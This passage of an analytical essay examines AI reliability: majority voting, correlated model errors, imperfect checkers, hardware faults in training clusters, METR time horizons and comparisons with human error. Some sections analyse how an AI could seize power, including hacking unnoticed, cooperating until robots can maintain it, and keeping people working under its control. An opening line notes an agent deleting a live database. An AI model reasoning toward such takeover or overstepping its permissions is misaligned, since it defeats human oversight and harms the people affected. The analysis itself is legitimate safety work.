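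The example works only if the check catches every mistake and the AI can undo its actions. Replit's agent deleted a live database, but Lemkin got his data back because an earlier state of it still existed. An AI can't return a conversation to an earlier state after an official becomes suspicious.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Redundancy can correct an error even when nobody knows which component made it. John von Neumann published the classic result in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), when computers ran on vacuum tubes that often burned out. He imagined replacing each wire in a machine with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal. At regular stages, simple devices would take a majority vote among wires from the bundle to keep errors from accumulating. Von Neumann showed that even if the voting devices could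 also fail, the machine could be as reliable as its designer wanted, provided that each part's failure rate was below a certain threshold, failures were independent, and the bundles were large enough. He estimated that a bundle might need thousands of wires.

Majority voting works on a small scale as well. Suppose one copy of a system is right 90 per cent of the time. Three independent copies reach the right majority if all three are right, or if exactly two are:

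0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

With five copies, the figure is 99.1 per cent. Voting improves accuracy only if each copy is right more than half the time. If each copy is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote among three is right only 35 per cent of the time.

The timing of the vote also matters. If a system is right 90 per cent of the time at each of 100 steps, it completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts, and voting on finished attempts is useless because almost all of them are wrong. Voting at every step raises the chance of completing the task to 42 per cent with five copies and 91 per cent with nine.

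### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied this idea to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with D disks takes at least 2^D − 1 moves. In earlier experiments, leading language models had managed five or six disks but failed almost completely with more. The researchers used 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves.

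They asked for each move in a separate request to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. The request contained the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, both of which went into the next request. The system repeated each request until one reply had three more votes than any other. It also threw away any reply that was unusually long or in the wrong format, because the researchers had noticed that the model's reasoning had often gone wrong in such replies.

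If each reply is right with probability p, and all wrong replies agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins by a lead of k votes with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With replies of normal length, the model made an error in roughly one of every thousand steps. At that rate, the chance of a million correct moves in a row without voting would be practically zero. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes reduces wrong decisions to about one in a billion steps. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks would not need many more votes per step.

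The system made every move correctly. A few moves were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting, but errors were close enough to independent for the method to work. In two runs on 10,000 sampled moves, the model never got the same move wrong in both runs.

This shows that a fallible language model can carry out a very long plan perfectly. But the puzzle suited the method extremely well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to follow it. Each move depends only on the current position and the previous move, which fit in a few lines of a request. Each step has one right reply, so a computer can count votes by exact match. The researchers also knew every right answer in advance, so they could measure the error rate and choose the size of the lead before paying for the full run.

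Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program could solve the puzzle, and say they chose the puzzle to study execution separately from insight. They leave open whether important real problems can be divided so finely. Processing tax returns seems a promising candidate, but much of the difficulty in scientific research is working out what the steps are. They also argue that dividing work this way makes AI safer, because each agent sees only a tiny piece of the task and has little opportunity to conspire with others. That seems right when people choose the overall plan, but an AI that chose the plan could use the same technique to carry it out with weak and error-prone helpers.

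### When copies make the same mistake

Majority voting fails when most of the voters make the same mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test in which 15 models answered multiple-choice legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent, worse than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

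Using models from different companies does not necessarily help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both had got wrong. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer more than 99 per cent of the time. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, which weakens the case for making AI dependable by having good models check one another.

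Even a modest overlap in the copies' errors limits how accurate voting can be. Suppose each copy is right 90 per cent of the time, as before, but half of its errors are on questions that every copy gets wrong. Five copies then reach about 94.9 per cent instead of 99.1, and adding more cannot raise accuracy above 95. Hägele and colleagues found the same limit, since averaging did not reduce bias.

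Voting probably worked for the disks and failed for Colombian law because the mistakes were of different kinds. Arbuzov and colleagues distinguish slips in reasoning, which vary from one attempt to the next, from gaps in knowledge, which make every attempt fail in the same way. They cite an experiment in which taking the most common of several answers raised a model's score on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. Asking again would not help a model that had never learned the relevant statute. Arbuzov and colleagues concede that nobody can reliably predict which kind of error a new task will bring out.

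### Checkers that let mistakes through

An alternative to voting is to let a model try repeatedly until its answer passes a test. This can work even when most attempts fail, because only one has to succeed. Programmers can do this easily, because they already write automated tests for their code.

This method fails when a wrong answer passes the test. If 20 per cent of a model's attempts at a problem are correct and another 5 per cent are wrong but pass, then one accepted answer in five is wrong. More attempts increase the chance of getting an accepted answer but don't improve that ratio. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied the problem in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first circulated as *Inference Scaling fLaws*), using two standard sets of programming exercises. They had models of varying strength write programs until one passed the original tests, then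 ran the accepted programs through a much more thorough set of tests.

The weaker models produced more programs that passed the first tests but failed the second. Some did this so often that even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of the best models. Stroebl and colleagues also found that if a hidden bug does harm, the best number of attempts is often below ten, because a problem that a model has failed several times is probably hard, and an answer that finally passes is more likely to contain a hidden bug. When a bug did more harm than a correct program did good, it was sometimes best for a weak model not to try at all. All of these models are now old, but the ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any model whose checker sometimes accepts wrong answers.

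### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the main exception, because a proof checker, the kind of program used in formal verification, can confirm every step of a proof. Stroebl and colleagues call it an "oracle" for this reason. It may reject a valid argument written in the wrong form, but it does not accept an invalid one.

This means that whoever searches for the proof hardly needs to be reliable. If a model finds a valid proof once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 99.3 per cent chance of finding at least one in 5,000. The checker rejects the failures, which use up only computing time, and the proof that remains is as certain as one from a mathematician who never errs. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a widely used proof-checking language.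 That month it also released a Lean-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many results in computer science had relied on.

People still have to check that the Lean statement means what they think it means, much as engineers who verify software have to get the specification right. But a theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so they have much less to read.

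### Tasks that nobody can check in time

Most work is harder to check than a proof but easier to check than a pure guess. Tests catch many of the bugs in a program but not all, while a company may wait ten years to learn whether its strategy was sound. An AI can ask a hundred copies of itself to vote on the strategy, but their agreement is very weak evidence if they all rely on the same false belief about the market.

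A plan to seize power would contain steps of both kinds. An AI trying to break into a computer would know almost at once whether it had succeeded, and could work by trial and error as long as nobody noticed the failed attempts. It would have much more trouble predicting whether soldiers would obey its orders, or how a government would react to the first sign of a revolt. The compounding argument is strongest for steps like these, which an AI could neither rehearse properly nor undo.

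## Whether hardware faults limit large AI systems

The mistakes in the last section could all happen on a computer that works perfectly. But chips also break, and developers train large AI models on tens of thousands of them at once. If one broken chip can stop the whole training run, hardware faults might limit AI no matter how good the models become.

### How chips go wrong

Chips wear out as heat and electric current gradually change their transistors and wires, until a circuit responds too slowly or not at all. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of manufacturing defect: flaws that the factory's tests missed and weak spots that fail early in a chip's working life. A defective circuit may work most of the time and give wrong values only at certain temperatures or voltages, or with certain numbers.

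Radiation causes a briefer fault. A particle, often from a cosmic ray, strikes the chip and turns a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. This "bit flip" leaves the chip undamaged, so the same calculation will probably come out right next time. Error-correcting memory stores a few extra check bits with the data and can usually use them to find the flipped bit and change it back. But it doesn't protect the circuits that do the arithmetic.

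Any of these faults can cause silent data corruption, which is a wrong result without any error signal. This makes it harder to notice than a dead chip.

### Why failures are routine in a large cluster

Suppose that each chip fails once in five years on average and that failures are independent. A cluster of N chips then has a failure every 5/N years on average, which is about every 2.7 hours for 16,000 chips and every 26 minutes for 100,000. *MCCL* (2026) cites a similar estimate that a job on 100,000 chips would probably stop within half an hour if each network link failed once in five years.

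When one chip fails, the others have to wait because they work in step. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel. Each GPU processes its share of the data, and then they all combine their results before any can continue.

The best-known record comes from Meta, which trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the job stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions and attributed about 78 per cent of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, which is about one every four hours. Later papers often quote a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that figure counts all 466 interruptions, including planned maintenance and software bugs.

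The individual GPUs were very reliable. GPU problems caused roughly 270 of the interruptions, or about one per GPU every nine years. The run was productive more than 90 per cent of the time and needed significant intervention from staff only three times.

### What failures cost

The main remedy for faults during training is to save checkpoints and restart from the latest one. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that saves a checkpoint after every training step and adds less than 0.9 per cent to the running time. ByteDance also keeps tested spare machines switched on. When its software cannot quickly identify the faulty machine, it removes a whole group of suspect machines, because leaving thousands of GPUs idle during a search would waste more computing time.

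Hardware failures interrupted the training of Gemini 2.5 several times an hour, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Google's system kept training on the remaining chips at about 97 per cent of full speed, so each interruption lasted tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more.

Restarting everything stops being practical at some size. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, estimate that a Meta cluster of that size has a failure every 18 minutes. A full restart takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves only 8 minutes in every 18 for training. A rough formula shows how bad this is. If one GPU causes a failure every T minutes on average and a restart takes r minutes, a cluster of N GPUs does the work of

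N × (1 − rN/T)

If each GPU fails on average once every 1.8 million minutes (about 3.4 years), and each failure stops the whole cluster for a ten-minute restart, the cluster does the most work at about 90,000 GPUs. Adding more would reduce its total output, because the extra restarts would lose more work than the extra GPUs contribute.

Hardware faults therefore limit the size of a cluster, but the limit depends on how quickly the operators can recover. Salpekar and colleagues divided the cluster into groups that each hold a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts while the others go on training. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay from ten minutes to three. By the same formula, the shorter delay raises the best cluster size to about 300,000 GPUs. They found no significant harm to the model's quality, though they tested that on only 256 GPUs.

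| Training run | Chips | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 (2024) | about 16,000 | over 90% |
| ByteDance (2025) | 9,600 | up to 97% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 (2025) | several groups of 8,960 | 93.4% |
| Meta (2026) | about 32,000 | 95–97% |
| Meta (2026), full restarts | about 100,000 | 44% (estimate) |
| Meta (2026), group restarts | about 100,000 | 80% |

Companies measure these losses differently, but they are mostly between 3 and 20 per cent. They used to be higher. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a survey in which failures took up 56 per cent of the training time of OPT-175B, a Meta model from 2022. However, a new type of chip can introduce new faults. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that when Meta began using AMD chips alongside Nvidia chips, its engineers had to fix several unfamiliar faults before the failure rate fell to less than half its peak.

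All these figures are for training. A finished model needs far fewer chips to answer a question than it needed for training, so a broken chip interrupts much less work. Huang, Di and Li (2026) note in *Not All Errors Are Equal* that a single GPU can run a model with about 20 billion parameters. The leading models are bigger, but their operators can run many separate copies, and one copy's failure does not stop the rest.

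### Wrong results without an alarm

Restarts help only when somebody notices the fault. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) described a case at Facebook in which files kept disappearing from a database. *Unreliability At Scale* (2021), a blog post with long extracts from the paper, explains how engineers traced the losses to a single core, one of the separate calculating units on a processor chip. When this core calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, it returned 0 instead of 156, though it got 1.1⁵² right. The program used such results to work out file sizes, so it treated some files as empty and did not save them, and the machine's logs showed nothing wrong.

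Google had the same problem and found a few such cores in every several thousand machines. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) calls them "mercurial". One core consistently made a mistake when encrypting data and a matching mistake when decrypting it, so it could read its own files perfectly, but any other core that decrypted them produced gibberish.

Defective chips are a much larger source of silent errors than radiation. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports that the median defective AI chip gave a wrong output about once every six or seven weeks of checked running time. Factory tests cannot catch every defective chip, partly because some become defective after testing. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance. Only a quarter of the cases were found before the GPUs went into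 service, and 40 per cent appeared after about a year. Standard stress tests missed more than 60 per cent of the GPUs.

These faults waste a lot of engineers' time because they look like software bugs. Zheng and colleagues restarted the same job ten times from the same checkpoint. The training error suddenly jumped in six of the runs, at different points, and stayed normal in the other four. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven machines, and some of the investigations took days. In one investigation, 32 of the model's two trillion parameters had suddenly increased by more than ten million.

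*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the best recent estimate of how common silent corruption is in training. It reports 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. *Gemini* (2023) had estimated one every week or two for Google's first Gemini models. Most of the 18 incidents did not set off the training software's usual alarms.

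The remedy is to repeat a calculation and compare the answers, which takes much less hardware than von Neumann's bundles of wires. Engineers first have to remove the ordinary randomness from training, so that working chips always give identical answers. Google then repeats any step that looks suspicious. In the Gemini 2.5 run, it repeated 0.25 per cent of steps and found real corruption in 6 per cent of those, or about one step in 6,700 overall. Lei and colleagues check selected calculations continuously and repeat the doubtful ones while GPUs would otherwise be idle, which reduces speed by 0.86 per cent.

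### What a wrong number does to a neural network

A computer stores most of a model's numbers in a form like scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and others for the exponent. Flipping a bit in the last digits hardly changes the number, but in an example from Tyagi and colleagues, a flip in the exponent turns 3.141 into 3,248.

Tyagi and colleagues simulated faults in a detailed design of Nvidia's H100 chip, recorded what the wrong outputs looked like, and introduced similar errors into 7,664 training runs of two small language models. Depending on the model and the number format, between 57 and 76 per cent of the runs produced final results as good as those of runs without faults. A fault that occurred in 1 per cent of training steps or fewer had no measurable effect on how well the model predicted text. Training is already noisy, and later correct steps can make up for a bad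 one. GPUs also average some of their results, so one GPU's mistake may have very little effect.

Faults severely damaged some models. With one number format and a fault at every step, the median model had a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) of 28.58, against 28.54 without faults, but the worst 5 per cent of models scored 192 or higher. With the least precise format, about 42 per cent of the smaller model's runs crashed. Some models with normal perplexity also did worse on reading tests, so a developer who looked only at the training curve would have missed the damage.

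The most harmful hardware faults can be hard to notice at first. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced faults into different parts of small models during training. In most parts, the training error rose sharply and then fell back. Faults in the numbers that determine which earlier words a model attends to had little immediate effect but did the most lasting damage. Xia and colleagues therefore repeat those calculations and only monitor the others, which makes training 1.65 to 6.76 per cent slower. Experiments like these require many complete training runs, so nobody has done them on the largest models.

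A fault can also affect a finished model while it is generating an answer. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) reports that flips in the low-order bits are almost harmless. But *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a single high-order flip in a medical model altered the text of 85 per cent of the answers that would otherwise have been correct, though the altered answers were not necessarily wrong. Huang and colleagues found that faults do more harm early on, when the model processes the question and produces the first token of its answer. They suggest generating that token twice.

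### Power, factories and repair crews

Every remedy discussed so far assumes that someone eventually replaces the broken parts. A better version of the hardware argument is therefore that AI is limited by its need for human labour.

*ReviveMoE* cites IBM's experience that 2 to 5 per cent of its AI hardware failed each month, and that many failures needed repair by the manufacturer. If nobody made those repairs and every failure was permanent, a cluster would lose half its machines in just under three years at the lower rate, and in a little over a year at the higher one. An AI that needed only a tenth of the cluster could last about four to nine and a half years. These figures are rough because some failures need no repair, which would lengthen the times, while ageing would shorten them.

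Electricity would run out much sooner. Data centres' backup generators usually have only enough fuel for a few days. Data centres also need constant cooling, and even during Llama 3's training, midday heat slowed the GPUs by 1 or 2 per cent. That cluster's power draw could change by tens of megawatts in an instant, which strained the local grid. New chips depend on a longer chain of people. The most advanced factories use lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, which needs parts from many specialised suppliers.

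An AI that killed most people, or turned them all against it, would therefore soon lose its power supply and could not replace its chips. This dependence gives a competent AI a good reason not to attack early. It also lets people resist, because power workers and technicians could refuse to serve a system they knew to be hostile. The staff of Lanier's planet of helpdesks, which he meant as a joke about drudgery, would have considerable power over the machines.

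One reply is that this protection lasts only until machines can do the upkeep themselves. An AI that understood its position could cooperate until then, and in the *AI 2027* scenario the AI turns on humanity only after it has built a large robot economy. But such an AI would have to replace nearly the whole supply chain. If robots could do everything except make one type of lens, the AI would still need the people who make that lens, unless it had a large enough stockpile.

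The other reply is that people may go on doing the work. A technician who replaces a server usually doesn't know what was running on it, and an AI with money could pay for maintenance like any other customer. People also work for those they hate when refusing is dangerous. The German forces that occupied France in the Second World War relied on French railway workers, most of whom kept the trains running. Some also sabotaged the lines, particularly around the Allied landings in 1944, so the Germans' dependence gave the workers some power, but it had not prevented the occupation.

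The second reply is more serious. An AI that needs people has a reason to keep them alive and working, but not to leave them in charge. Its dependence on them therefore protects strongly against sudden extermination, but much less against a takeover in which most people keep their jobs.

### How far automated upkeep has come

Software already handles much of the work of keeping a cluster running, as it did for Llama 3. Zheng and colleagues' system has cut the time needed to find a GPU with silent faults from days to under an hour. Some failures can also be fixed without manual repair. *Leto* (2026) cites 19 large ByteDance jobs in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs that put the share at 73 per cent.

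Physical work is much less automated. When a server fails, software can drop it from a training job, but a technician still has to remove it from the rack. Chip factories move silicon wafers between machines automatically but employ many engineers to keep those machines working. Nobody has yet run a chip factory or a power grid entirely without people.

A data centre can run for two years without repairs. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container of 864 servers off Orkney, in Scotland, and raised it two years later. Nobody touched the servers in that time, though their electricity came through a cable from the shore. Microsoft reported that they failed at one-eighth the rate of similar servers on land. It thought that the dry nitrogen inside the container and the absence of people knocking into things had helped.

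## How reliable AI agents are compared with people

If an AI only needs to outperform humans, it matters how often each succeeds at the same work. Researchers have begun to measure this, but they know much more about AI success rates than human ones.

### Measuring tasks by human time

METR's time horizons, which Ord used to work out half-lives, measure a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. They therefore reflect how difficult the work is, not how long the agent takes. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

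METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. Each agent then tries every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

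P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

An AI agent with a two-hour horizon can succeed consistently at some two-hour tasks and fail consistently at others, rather than having an even chance at each. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

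Across all models since 2019, horizons doubled about every 196 days, but for models since 2023 METR put the doubling time at 131 days. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50 per cent horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR had already measured about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by early March. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of about 16 hours.

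Opus 4.6 had an 80 per cent horizon of a little over an hour. Mythos had one of about four hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

When METR added Mythos, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

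The curve can also give odd results near this limit. A researcher at METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Although the altered results described a better agent, the 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve and stretched it towards longer tasks. Without them the curve was steeper, and the 80 per cent horizon almost doubled. Leaving out the tasks METR has made public also cut the 50 per cent horizon, to about seven hours.

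Difficulty for an AI also doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. An AI can therefore progress from three-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

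METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon. To measure one, it would need many more tasks, including very short ones, which are hard to design and to time people on. A few broken tasks could also badly distort the result. If an agent succeeds at 98 of 100 tasks and both failures come from scoring errors, its true failure rate might be anything from zero to a few per cent.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist Gary Marcus calls 50 per cent a low bar and considers the lack of data at 95 or 99 per cent a serious gap. METR replies, in effect, that it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because its 50 and 80 per cent horizons have followed very similar trends. That is a reasonable guess about the direction, but it doesn't show how long those horizons are today.

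In November 2026 METR published results on a harder set of tasks, having added much longer and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remained weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding.

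### Doing the same thing twice

Rabanser and colleagues found much slower progress when they measured reliability directly. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and combining them. In τ-bench, the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for an airline's customers. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 had faults such as wrong answer keys.

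Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail a fifth of the time. They also asked the agent how confident it was in its work, and had a language model check whether it had broken any rules. From the results, they calculated twelve measures in four groups.

| Dimension | What the measures cover | Result |
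|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, steps and cost | Outcomes still vary a lot |
| Robustness (3) | Whether success survives tool failures, new formats and rewording | Good, except for rewording |
| Predictability (3) | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success | Better calibrated, otherwise mixed |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Far fewer violations in recent models |

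A well-calibrated agent succeeds about 80 per cent of the time when it reports 80 per cent confidence. But an agent that reports 80 per cent for every task can be perfectly calibrated without helping its user tell which fifth of the work to check. The researchers therefore separately measured how well agents' confidence distinguished their successes from their failures. This ability improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors.

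Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. The score therefore doesn't include the large improvement in following rules. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can approach a task in more ways.

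The Princeton team tried to separate reliability from success, while METR measures how often agents succeed. Their findings therefore need not conflict, although an agent whose 80 per cent horizon keeps doubling must be getting more reliable in some sense.

Suppose an old agent always succeeds at five tasks out of ten and always fails at the other five. A new agent always succeeds at the first five and succeeds half the time at the rest. The success rate has risen from 50 to 75 per cent, and the new agent does no worse on any task. But outcome consistency has fallen from 1 to 0.5, because the results on the last five tasks are no longer predictable.

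On METR's curve, by contrast, a longer horizon means fewer failures at any given task length. With β at 0.6, which roughly fits Opus 4.6, an agent's success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 50 to 82 per cent when its 50 per cent horizon grows from one hour to 12. METR also found that its curves predicted new results best when every model had the same β. In that case the 80 per cent horizon is always the same fraction of the 50 per cent one, so the two have to rise together. Their parallel growth is therefore very little evidence of whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.

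An AI's chance of completing a plan depends mainly on how often it succeeds, but its supervisors can anticipate its failures only to the extent that it is consistent and predictable. If success rates improve faster than consistency and predictability, agents become more effective without becoming much easier to oversee.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

Benchmark tasks are more clearly defined than real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas employees often have to find out what a colleague wants. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete real research tasks at the company without human help.

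| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates varied widely by type of work. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds success rates of 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. It also reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

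Naam, a critic of forecasts based on METR's chart, estimates from such data that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. As a quick check, fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two October figures, with the tasks treated as three and six hours long, gives a similar 80 per cent horizon of about 17 minutes and a 50 per cent horizon of about two hours 20 minutes.

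That is far below what the benchmark suggests. Naam puts the gap at 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google, using horizons extrapolated from a general index of AI capability. Some of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If experts are ten times faster, the remaining gap is three- or fourfold, and messier tasks could well account for that.

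OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to give their agents. They may hold back tasks they expect the agents to fail, which would make the agents look better, or assign harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. A 46 per cent success rate isn't necessarily worse than a person's. Many research tasks that people expect to finish in an afternoon take a week or never work.

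### Comparing agents with METR's testers

METR's human testers failed too, and quite often on long tasks. This led to a proposal to measure the task length up to which an agent is more reliable than the testers, instead of the length at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent (its 50 per cent horizon). For GPT-5 the new measure gave about 4.5 hours, nearly twice its 50 per cent horizon. Horizons measured this way doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every seven months for the 50 per cent horizon over the same period.

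Claude Opus 4.5, released later, had a human-relative horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. The person who proposed the measure warned against reading much into this figure. If people with better incentives could do about twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks, the same model's horizon would be only 36 minutes.

The reason is in the formula. If the agent has a 50 per cent horizon of h₁ and a slope of β₁, and the humans have h₂ and β₂, the curves cross at a task length t where

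ln t = (β₁ ln h₁ − β₂ ln h₂) / (β₁ − β₂)

When the two slopes are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and t can be very large. Suppose an agent has a horizon of five hours and a slope of 0.7, and people have a horizon of 90 minutes. If the human slope is 0.5, people complete 26 per cent of 12-hour tasks and the curves cross at about 101 hours. If the human slope is 0.6, people complete 22 per cent of 12-hour tasks and the curves cross at nearly 6,900 hours. A difference of four percentage points in the human success rate, which METR measured on very few tasks, therefore makes t almost 70 times as large.

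The testers are not ideal for this comparison. METR asked them to work quickly and chose them mainly to measure how long tasks take, so some failures may only mean that a tester gave up. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises the sample of people as very small and biased.

Human failures also affect METR's ordinary horizons. METR averages only the times from successful attempts, but a task that half the people fail is probably harder than those times suggest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with the failed attempts included, which raised them by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, so the speed of progress is much better established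 than the level that agents have reached.

On short, self-contained software tasks, the best agents of 2025 were already more reliable than the professionals METR had hired, and later agents are better. Nobody has shown that agents are more reliable than people who know the project and have a strong reason to finish.

### How often people make mistakes

METR's researcher mentions studies of human reliability that suggest people fail at trivial tasks 0.5 to 1 per cent of the time. At those rates, a person would complete 100 such steps without a mistake 37 to 61 per cent of the time. People still manage long jobs because they notice and fix many of their mistakes.

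Medicine has better figures, since researchers have watched people do the same job thousands of times. In a 2003 study, Elizabeth Flynn and colleagues checked 4,481 prescriptions at 50 American pharmacies and found errors in 77, or 1.7 per cent, of which they judged only five clinically important. Errors were more common in giving patients their drugs. Kenneth Barker and colleagues, in *Medication Errors Observed in 36 Health Care Facilities* (2002), compared 3,216 doses with the doctors' orders and found errors in 19 per cent. Of the errors, 43 per cent were doses given at the wrong time, the most common kind, and about 7 per cent might have harmed someone.

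A pharmacy that gets 98.3 per cent of prescriptions right would fail the standard of at least 99.9 per cent that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan want for high-stakes AI agents. Pharmacists and patients catch some of the remaining errors, and most of those errors do little harm, so the comparison doesn't show that the standard is too strict. But a hospital deciding whether to use an AI agent would want to know how often its staff make mistakes now, and in most professions nobody has measured this.

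These human figures cannot be compared with an agent's score on airline bookings. A fair test would give people and agents the same prescriptions, interruptions and chance to ask a doctor, and would give a fatal dose more weight than a late one.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

Driving offers the closest thing to a fair comparison between AI agents and people. Many people drive, police record many of their crashes, and American regulators require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. In a peer-reviewed 2024 paper, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, studied about seven million miles driven by its cars with no one at the wheel. They reported 0.6 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 2.8 for human drivers in the same areas.

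Their next paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), covered Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death than the human benchmark. Such crashes are rare, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 39 to 99 per cent. The cars did best at intersections, where they had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles.

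Waymo's own staff did this research. They raised the human rate of injury crashes to account for those that drivers don't report to the police, and they limited the comparison to ordinary streets because the cars were not carrying passengers on motorways. All four cities also have mild winters. Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding, who don't work for Waymo, reported a more mixed result in *Nature Communications* in 2024. They matched accident reports for automated and human-driven vehicles and found that the automated ones had lower odds of an accident in most situations, but about five times the odds at dawn and dusk and about twice the odds when turning. Their study is a weaker guide to overall risk because it used accident reports and not miles driven.

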